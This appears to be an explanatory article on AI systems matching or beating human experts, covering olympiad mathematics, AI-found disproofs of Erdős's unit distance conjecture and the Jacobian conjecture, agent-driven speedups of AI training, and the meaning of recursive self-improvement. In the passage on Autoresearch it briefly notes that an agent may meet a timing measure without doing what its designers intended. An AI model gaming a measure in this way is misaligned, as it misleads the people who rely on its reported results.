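# AI against human experts in mathematics and in speeding up AI training

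## What it means for AI to beat experts, and what self-improvement would require

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. They also matched or beat human experts on some tests of making AI training faster or better, though humans stayed ahead on others. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on vast amounts of it. Many worked as agents, meaning they ran code and used other tools over many steps towards a goal.

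The mathematics and the training work attract attention for different reasons. Proving an old conjecture is evidence of reasoning ability, because nobody could have put the answer into the training data. Speeding up training matters because it is part of AI R&D, the research and engineering companies do to make AI models, which covers ideas, code, experiments, training runs and evaluation. If AI systems could do all of AI R&D, each generation of models could build the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. An AI system that beats experts at one measurable task may still be far from building its successor, though headlines often conflate the two. How far depends on the task and on how much of the remaining work people still do.

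### Checking a mathematical result

Other mathematicians still check most proofs by reading them line by line for a step that does not follow. For a long proof in a specialised field, only a few dozen people may be able to do this. It can take them months or years, and they sometimes miss a mistake.

Some mathematical results can be checked with hardly any reading. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture that something holds in every case, and often anyone can check it by direct calculation. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured, in effect, that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers of positive whole numbers. In 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Although these numbers were hard to find, checking them takes only a few minutes of arithmetic.

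A person or an AI system can also write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which the definitions, theorem and proof are stated so exactly that a computer can check every step. Readers then don't have to trust the author or check each step themselves. They still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they had in mind, because the computer will also accept a correct proof of a different statement.

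AI systems tackled competition problems before open ones. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had earned full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

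The people who set a competition problem already have a solution, know that a gifted teenager can find it in a few hours, and have agreed how to mark it. The statement of an open problem, however, may be false, or true but out of reach of every known method, and a mathematician can spend years on it without learning which. It also has no marking scheme, so a proposed solution has to go through one of the checks above.

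### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers set them in two main stages.

In pre-training, the model reads text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly it predicted the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability q, the loss is −ln q. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one twentieth gives about 3.0. Engineers average the loss over many tokens and try to lower that average.

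They do so in training steps. At each step the model processes a batch of text, and the computer works out the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The optimiser, a rule for turning the batch's errors into changes in the parameters, then adjusts them all. The simplest optimiser is

θ_new = θ_old − η × g,

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the adjustment. Optimisers in practical use are more elaborate; many keep a running memory of earlier gradients. A training run is the whole sequence of steps, which ends when the loss is low enough or the budget runs out.

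Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. Engineers train it on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning works best when attempts can be graded easily and reliably, as with mathematics problems that have known answers or code that must pass a set of tests.

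The duration of a training run is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. A better optimiser can reduce the number of steps, and a better kernel reduces the time each one takes. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Rewriting it for speed leaves the result the same, apart from rounding. Researchers can also change the data or the model's design, which may affect both the number of steps and the time per step.

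Researchers often measure the computing used in training in H100 hours. An H100 hour is one hour of work by a single H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The measure names the chip because newer chips do far more work in an hour than older ones. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives an example. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 took 168 hours to train on 32 chips, or 5,376 chip-hours. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, later trained Nanochat, a chatbot of about the same ability, in three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours. Part of that 224-fold reduction came from newer chips rather than better training methods.

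### Four questions for every case

Reports that an AI system has beaten experts leave a good deal open, and the same four questions help with nearly all of them:

1. Who or what was the human comparison?
2. Did the humans and the AI system have equal budgets of time, tools and computing?
3. Who or what checked the result?
4. What did people supply: the problem, the measure of success, hints, the selection of which results to publish?

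The 2025 Olympiad shows why it matters which people an AI is compared with. Its contestants are school students under 20, not research mathematicians. According to the newspaper Dawn, about 10% of them won gold and five had perfect scores of 42, while a version of Google's Gemini with a reasoning mode called Deep Think scored 35. The model therefore performed at the level of the top tenth of an elite field of students, and at least five of them beat it.

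*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Gemini worked within the same 4.5-hour limit as the students and directly from the official problem wording. A year earlier, Google's systems had needed two to three days, and experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean. Gemini could do more than a student in the same time, however, because it explored many possible solutions at once, which no student can do.

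Olympiad coordinators graded Gemini's proofs by the criteria they use for students, but they vouched only for the answers, not for the system that produced them. OpenAI had not entered. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the company ran its own model on the problems under the contestants' rules and published its results before Google did. Luong and Lockhart write that Google gave Gemini a curated collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems. Students train on past solutions too, so this hardly disqualifies the result, but it does mean that the result is for a system people had prepared for the Olympiad.

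Karpathy's Nanochat raises the same questions in AI training. After some months of further work, Karpathy had cut the training time to just over two hours. He then handed the job to an agent, Autoresearch, which reached one hour and 48 minutes in two days and one hour and 39 minutes five days later, a total improvement of 18%. The expert baseline, meaning the result skilled humans reached on the same task, came from one unusually able man, who had led AI at the carmaker Tesla for five years. The agent needed only a week, compared with Karpathy's months, but it started from his finished program, after he had already made the easier improvements. Karpathy said that none of the agent's changes was particularly novel and that he had simply missed them.

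Timing how long training takes to reach a set loss gives a clearer result than a panel of graders, but a narrower one. An agent may satisfy the measure without doing what its designers intended, and a change that speeds up training for a small model may do nothing for a large one. Karpathy did not intervene while Autoresearch ran, but he had built the program it was improving and given it the goal.

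Open problems usually have no expert baseline in the strict sense, only a record of people who tried and failed. Nobody logs how many hours those people spent or how hard anyone has tried recently. If a company runs a model on several hundred open problems and announces only the five it solved, those solutions are still good mathematics, but readers cannot tell how often the model succeeds.

### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

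Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build better successors, which do the same in turn. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham credits the phrase to a 2007 paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People use the term in a strong and a weak sense, and much of the disagreement about whether self-improvement has begun comes from confusing the two.

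In the strong sense of self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human taking part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this sense in *When AI builds itself* and says that such a system does not exist yet but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has called this the "maximalist" version.

The weak sense covers any help that AI gives in building the next model. OpenAI's policy proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI development that AI itself accelerates, and OpenAI sees early signs of it in today's systems. On the loosest reading, it is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years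 used one generation of models to write code for the next. Clark's "prosaic" version is stricter, because it requires a speedup in the laboratories' productivity that compounds. That condition seems important, because a single gain of 18% is recursive only if it makes the next gain larger or brings it sooner.

OpenAI has also tried to make the strong sense measurable. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, equates recursive self-improvement with fully automated AI R&D and accepts either of two signs of it. One is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (about four weeks, in OpenAI's example), sustained for several months. A laboratory could in principle meet the speed criterion with people still making the main decisions, so even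 this definition does not fully distinguish fast research from autonomous research.

OpenAI calls this level Critical. The lower level, High, is self-improvement in the weak sense. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is OpenAI's first public model to meet its High threshold.

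Some researchers would reserve the term "self-improvement" for its strong sense. Richard Socher, who runs the start-up Recursive, argues in Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva* that an AI system that helps write code or trains a smaller model is doing automated research, which is at most a very weak form of self-improvement. Socher says the full form would need access to everything that shapes a model, including its training data, pre-training, post-training and what happens after release, though humans would still set the goals. Peter Bentley of University College London is more dismissive. He told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that programs have refined themselves in response to feedback for decades, and that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the outcome exhaustively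 in the real world.

AI development involves much more than the training run, as Bentley's conditions show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the research group Epoch AI's division of AI R&D into six phases: decide what to work on, design the idea, build the code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyse the results, and communicate them. By August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were using agents more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Some of the work is not technical. Hindustan Times notes that it may be a while before an AI system can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

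### Amdahl's law

How much does it help to automate some of these phases and not others? A rule from computer engineering gives a first answer. It takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) warned against expecting too much from machines with many processors. Suppose a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the faster part now takes p/s and the unchanged part still takes 1 − p, so the speedup of the whole is

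S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In a ten-week research project, writing and debugging code might take eight weeks, and choosing what to test and waiting for the chips to finish might take the other two. The share of the work that can be sped up, p, is then 0.8. If an agent does the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 2.8, so the overall speedup, S, is about 3.6. The work that wasn't sped up grows from a fifth of the schedule to more than two thirds. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take two weeks, so S could never exceed 5.

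Anthropic says it ran into this effect as Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review of that code became a new bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to be a further limit.

The formula holds p and the job fixed, but both can change in a laboratory. Researchers with faster tools may run more experiments instead of finishing the same ones early, and AI systems may take over tasks that used to belong to the slow part. A January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Hindustan Times, describes a scenario in which faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks. It is less clear that it would remove all of them, because an agent that writes an experiment in a minute still has to wait as long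 as a person would for the training run to end.

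## The unit distance conjecture, disproved in May 2026

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured an answer, and most specialists believed it for the next 80 years. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced, in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026), that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof and differing assessments of it from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

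### Counting unit distances in a grid

A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 pairs at distance one. A 3 × 3 square grid has nine points and 12 such pairs, six horizontal and six vertical, and a large square grid of n points has about 2n. In a triangular grid, the corners and centre of a regular hexagon give 12 pairs with only seven points. A large triangular grid gives about 3n pairs, because each interior point has six neighbours at distance one and each pair is shared by two points.

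All these counts grow in proportion to n. Erdős beat them by picking a longer distance in the square grid and then shrinking the grid until that distance became one. At distance √5, a grid point has eight neighbours, each one step away in one direction and two in the other. At distance √65 it has 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and at √1105 it has 32. The numbers 5, 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 are products of primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and each new prime of this sort doubles the number of neighbours. The grid has to be much wider than the chosen distance, or most of the neighbours fall outside it, so using more primes requires more points.

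Erdős balanced the two effects and obtained at least n^(1 + c/log log n) unit pairs, for some constant c > 0. Because log log n tends to infinity, though extremely slowly, the exponent approaches 1. He conjectured that no construction does essentially better, so that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. If he was right, no construction could reach even n^1.01 pairs for arbitrarily large n.

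Erdős also proved an upper bound of order n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius one cross in at most two points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since. Terence Tao gives one reason in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new. With a parabola in place of the unit circle, the maximum is of order n^(4/3), so a better bound would have to use a property of circles that parabolas lack.

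Evidence also supported the conjecture. Alon and two other mathematicians had proved that, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, n points form at most about n log n pairs at unit distance.

### From a grid to a tower of number systems

The model's construction generalises an algebraic version of Erdős's idea. This version treats the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Its squared length, a² + b², equals (a + bi)(a − bi). Among these numbers, called the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Likewise, 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) and 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i). Since 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, multiplying one factor from each of the three pairs gives a number of squared length 1105. There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose the factors, and rotating each product by quarter turns gives four numbers, which makes the 32 neighbours.

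A richer number system offers more choices. One example contains √3 as well as i, and its elements look like a + bi + c√3 + di√3. Such systems come from number fields. The degree of a field is the number of coefficients each element needs, which is four in this example. In a field of degree D, a suitable prime can break into D factors that form D/2 mirror pairs. With t such primes there are 2^(Dt/2) choices, compared with 2^t for the Gaussian integers.

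The number of points grows too, and Tao estimates the balance. If the primes are all of size about T, the construction needs n ≈ T^(Dt/2) points, and each has about 2^(Dt/2) partners. The number of unit pairs is therefore about

n × 2^(Dt/2) ≈ n^(1 + log 2 / log T).

The degree D cancels out of the exponent. If the field stays the same, the only way to get more points is to use more primes. The added primes are larger, so T grows and the bonus, log 2 / log T, shrinks to zero. Every fixed field therefore gives Erdős's bound, and people who tried one field after another saw no sign that the choice mattered. The OpenAI model instead kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so the bonus does not shrink.

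*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) explains the principle with a much easier example. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 distinct sums of two elements and 25 distinct differences. Lists of d elements from the set have 26^d sums and 25^d differences, so the tiny advantage for sums remains in the exponent however large d becomes. The same trick is harder with unit distances because the points must lie in the plane, where one cannot simply add dimensions.

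The construction gets around this by building the points in a high-dimensional space and then projecting them onto the plane. Numbers like a + bi + c√3 + di√3, with integer coefficients, crowd together in the plane, with infinitely many in any small disc. But each number has other versions, such as the one with −√3 in place of √3. Using all the versions as coordinates spreads the numbers out into a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. The construction keeps the lattice points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed radius, then drops all but one complex coordinate, which gives a different point in the plane for each lattice point. The model chose fields in which a number of length one in one version has length one in all of them. A unit step in the plane is then also a short step in the lattice, and enough of the points are still within the radius after that step.

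Producing those unit steps takes care because unique factorisation fails in most number fields. A prime may factor into ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to any number in the field. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, h, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number. If there are 2^m ways to choose one factor from each mirror pair, at least 2^m / h of the choices must fall in the same class. Dividing them all by one fixed member of the class gives that many numbers, and dividing each number by its mirror image gives a number of length exactly 1.

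The proof still needs infinitely many fields in which the same t primes split completely and h stays well below 2^m. The model got these from class field towers, which are infinite sequences of number fields, each containing the one before. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to prove that such towers exist, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna later developed a way to force chosen primes to split at every level. If f is half the degree of a field in the tower, then m = tf. When ℓ auxiliary primes are used to build the first field, h is at most H^f, where log H grows like ℓ log ℓ, while t can be about ℓ²/100. So 2^t exceeds H once ℓ is large enough, and the number of unit steps then grows at least as fast as (2^t/H)^f. The number of points, n, grows only exponentially in f, so there are at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely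 many n.

The model did not calculate a value for δ. In the version by Alon and colleagues, δ is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so small that n^δ does not reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Even this δ disproves the conjecture, which ruled out every fixed positive δ.

### The prompt and the checks

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reprints the prompt, which an AI wrote. The prompt states the conjecture, specifies what a proof or a disproof must establish, and rules out partial progress such as a better upper bound. It contains no hint about number fields and gives a proof and a disproof equal weight, which few human specialists had done.

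The model produced its answer, about three pages long, in one attempt. An AI grading system rated it as very probably correct before any person had studied it. According to *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026), Lijie Chen at OpenAI used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, also at OpenAI, verified the result. They then sent a draft to outside experts.

One of these was Daniel Litt, whom they approached because he knew the theory of class field towers. He was soon convinced. Not all nine acted as referees. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. A computer had not checked the full argument at that stage either. Morrison states the theorem in Lean as a challenge in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, and nobody had met it as of June 2026. Confidence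 in the result rests on specialists who read a short proof and then rebuilt it in several ways, which is strong evidence by the usual standards of mathematics.

The rebuilding also simplified the proof. Sawin noticed that a single splitting prime is enough with high powers of its factors, and the published version uses only the prime 101. Victor Wang suggested building the towers on quadratic fields instead of the model's cubic ones. The mathematicians also traced the ideas to their sources. Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the AI paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, and that readers would expect a human author who knew of that work to cite it.

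OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many problems were in the collection or how many wrong proofs the model produced for the others. Wood makes a similar point about AI in general, that readers learn nothing from one success about the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The problem itself is clearly important, though. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had put it on a list of the ten best on 16 April, a month before the announcement, and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

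### How original was it, and compared with whom?

Gowers would not have hesitated to recommend the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, and he thinks no earlier AI proof came close. Arul Shankar, who read the model's working, says the model produced ingenious ideas of its own. He notes that most of the working was a search for a counterexample rather than an attempt to prove the conjecture, which nearly everybody believed.

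Others among Alon and colleagues were more reserved. Bloom was a little less surprised once he heard that the result was a counterexample, and less still once he saw that it was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own grid. He also thinks some geometers will be disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools and the disproof did not. Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it.

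Gowers tries to make the proof's difficulty more precise by asking how many hints an expert would need to find it. The list might be short: look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and try fields of growing degree with primes of bounded size. He guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, how few different distances n points can determine, would need a much longer list.

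Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about ideal classes for another purpose, and coding theorists had long built lattices from class field towers. But those applications were high-dimensional from the start, and letting the degree go to infinity for a question about the plane was new. That step was probably harder to find than a short list of hints suggests, because the obvious first calculations give no sign that it will work.

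Experts had worked on the problem for 80 years. Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about it, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that many papers on it had brought little improvement. But Bloom thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove the conjecture, so the 80 years may overstate how hard experts looked for a counterexample. To find one, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture against Erdős's stated belief, expect other number fields to help, and know enough class field theory to finish, and very few people met all four conditions.

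Jacob Tsimerman came closest among the nine. He worked briefly on a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree but made no progress. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found this daunting because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. The closest thing to an expert baseline is therefore one specialist's brief attempt.

Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Nobody can test this now, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Even if Wood is right, her hypothetical team would have been told to look for a counterexample, and the model was not. She adds that without the AI's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a team. The case therefore shows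 that the AI did better than the mathematical community, given how mathematicians actually spent their time, but it does not show that the AI would have outperformed the best available team on equal terms.

### Improvements and other routes

People and AI systems improved the bound within days. Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014, partly by allowing small primes that the model's argument had to skip. The online table *Erdős unit distance exponent* records later improvements. On 21 May a contributor used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find better sets of primes for Sawin's formula and reached 1.0318. By about 25 May Naslund, working with the same model, had reached 1.03583, still the record when Tao wrote in July. Sawin also proved that this method cannot exceed about 1.243, so closing the gap to 4/3 would take another idea or a better upper bound.

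The method soon proved useful on other problems. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used fields of growing degree to disprove the well-known conjecture that a finite set of numbers must have nearly as many different sums or different products as its size allows. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applied similar fields to another geometric question. Its acknowledgments credit the decisive new idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro.

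Other AI systems have since reached related results. Researchers using Anthropic's Mythos found a construction that needs less number theory and gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, uses another method. Both results give more pairs than Erdős's grid and refute the sharper form of his conjecture, n^(1 + C/log log n), but their exponents tend to 1, so unlike OpenAI's proof, neither refutes the weaker form, n^(1+o(1)). *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents, all running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that arrived at the central design of OpenAI's proof after 15 rounds of exploration. Its developers chose the problem after an AI had solved it, so they knew that an AI could, which OpenAI had not known.

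## The Jacobian conjecture, refuted in July 2026

Two months after the unit distance disproof, AI helped disprove another famous conjecture. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, posted on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check it with some algebra and a little calculus, whereas only specialists in algebraic number theory could properly check the unit distance disproof.

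Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version of the conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. The well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who claimed proofs, but all the proofs contained errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. In 1998 the Fields medallist Stephen Smale put the conjecture on a list of 18 major problems for the coming century.

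### Polynomial maps and their determinants

A polynomial map turns a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A simple example in two variables is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

The map (x + y², y) sends (1, 3) to (10, 3). Its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), so the inverse is a polynomial map too. The map (x², y) has no inverse, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

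The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes space near each point. It is the determinant of a square table of partial derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For F the rows are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. For (x², y) it is 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0, where the map folds the plane over. At any point where the determinant is not zero, the map can at least be undone locally, because nearby inputs all have different outputs.

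If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its determinant must be a non-zero constant. By the chain rule, the determinants of the map and its inverse multiply to 1, and two polynomials whose product is 1 must both be constants. Keller asked about the converse. The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map with a non-zero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse.

The variables are complex numbers, and a polynomial that is never zero on the complex numbers must be constant. The conjecture therefore amounts to the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility for polynomial maps, as Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. This implication is false for functions in general. For example, the map (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ) has Jacobian determinant 1 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0) and (2πi, 0) to the same point. Keller asked whether a polynomial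 map could do the same.

### Checking the counterexample

Alpöge's map has three inputs, x, y and z, and three outputs:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (0, 0, −1/4) every term vanishes except the z in f₁. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

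f₁ = −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Changing the signs of both x and y leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are zero here. So (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) have the same image.

The determinant takes more work. A computer algebra program gives −2 at once, but expanding it by hand is tedious. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, splits the map into simple steps and multiplies their determinants. Let

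u = 1 + xy, γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z, w = γu,

C = γx, P = 2γ + 4w − 3w², Q = γw + w² − w³.

Multiplying out shows that f₃ = C, f₂ = P/C and f₁ = Q/C². The steps and their determinants are:

1. (x, y, z) to (x, γ, u): x³
2. (x, γ, u) to (x, γ, w): γ
3. (x, γ, w) to (C, P, Q): γ × [2(γ + 2w − 3w²) − w(4 − 6w)] = 2γ²
4. (C, P, Q) to (C, P/C, Q/C²): 1/C³ = 1/(γ³x³)

The product is 2. These steps give the outputs in the order f₃, f₂, f₁. Swapping f₁ and f₃ restores Alpöge's order and changes the sign, so the determinant is −2. The calculation divides by x and γ, so it doesn't cover points where either is zero. But the determinant is a polynomial that equals −2 at all other points, so it equals −2 at these too.

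A factorisation shows even more quickly that the map has no polynomial inverse. Arno van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credits a former student, Stefan Maubach, with noticing that f₃ factorises as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If a polynomial inverse existed, substituting it into f₃ would have to give a single variable, but that variable would then be a product of two non-constant polynomials, which is impossible.

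Computers checked the result almost immediately. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on the proof-checking system Lean, said someone had already verified it in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently verified it in Isabelle/HOL, another such system.

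### Why the map was hard to find

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London says in Lidovky.cz's *Jazykový model vyvrátil desítky let starou matematickou doměnku* that the problem's solution is very hard to find but fairly easy to verify. Tao explains the difficulty by counting coefficients. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three outputs have 360 in total. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed.

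This count is a rough guide. The three outputs actually have degrees 7, 6 and 4, which lowers the totals to 679 conditions on 239 coefficients. Solutions exist even though there are more conditions than unknowns, since every invertible polynomial map of these degrees satisfies all the conditions. But a computer that tried coefficients at random would almost never find a map with constant determinant, and any it did find might well be invertible.

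The right assumptions about the map's form make the search far smaller. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. He took x + x²y + x³z as the third output, because it factorises and so rules out an inverse, and he assumed that z appears only to the first power in the other two. He then made the simplest choice at each step until only three unknown numbers remained. He found their values by solving a few equations, and the result was Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

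All of this takes only elementary algebra, so a person could have found the counterexample decades ago. But van den Essen already had Alpöge's map, so he knew that a counterexample existed in three dimensions. The factorisation of the map's third output then led him to his starting point.

### The structure behind the map

Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, complained to Roytburg that people could check the result but not yet tell a story about it. Tao published such a story that same day on the blog What's new. Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et², which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can serve as L, with the other two making up Q, so there are three ways to write the cubic as LQ.

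There is also some trivial freedom, because doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes it by requiring that

a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The left-hand side is the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when they share a root. When it equals 1, the root of L is not a root of Q. A slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which of them belongs to L. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally at every such pair, even though three pairs typically give the same product, a combination the conjecture ruled out.

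The conjecture, however, concerns maps from ordinary complex space to itself, and the pairs with resultant 1 form a four-dimensional set of a different shape. Tao reduces this set to three dimensions by keeping only the pairs whose product has an s²t coefficient of 1, so that ad + bc = 1. If a is not zero, the two equations determine d and e in terms of a, b and c. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must be 1, while d and e can be anything. In both cases, the pairs with a given value of a form a plane, and Tao finds polynomial coordinates that join these planes into an ordinary three-dimensional space. In those coordinates, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variable. Tao calls it a miracle that the shape works out and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

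The three points in the check now make sense. Their common image, (−1/4, 0, 0), corresponds to the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2),

and each point corresponds to a different choice of factor for L.

Gao describes a more geometric explanation by David Speyer, which also accounts for the letters in the determinant calculation. The point (P, Q) lies on a tangent line to the plane curve (4w − 3w², w² − w³), and a typical point of the plane lies on three of the curve's tangents. Two of these tangents merge when the point reaches the curve. This would normally make the determinant zero, but the divisions by C and C² send the merging inputs to infinity, so they never meet at an actual point.

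### Other dimensions

The counterexample extends easily to every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. In four dimensions, for example, the map (f₁, f₂, f₃, v) still has determinant −2, and points that merged before still merge if they have the same v. Gao also constructs maps in four and five dimensions that do not come from adding unchanged variables to a map in fewer dimensions, even after polynomial changes of coordinates. In three dimensions, a mathematician named Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples the day after Alpöge's post. For every whole number d ≥ 3, the family includes a map that typically sends d points to one.

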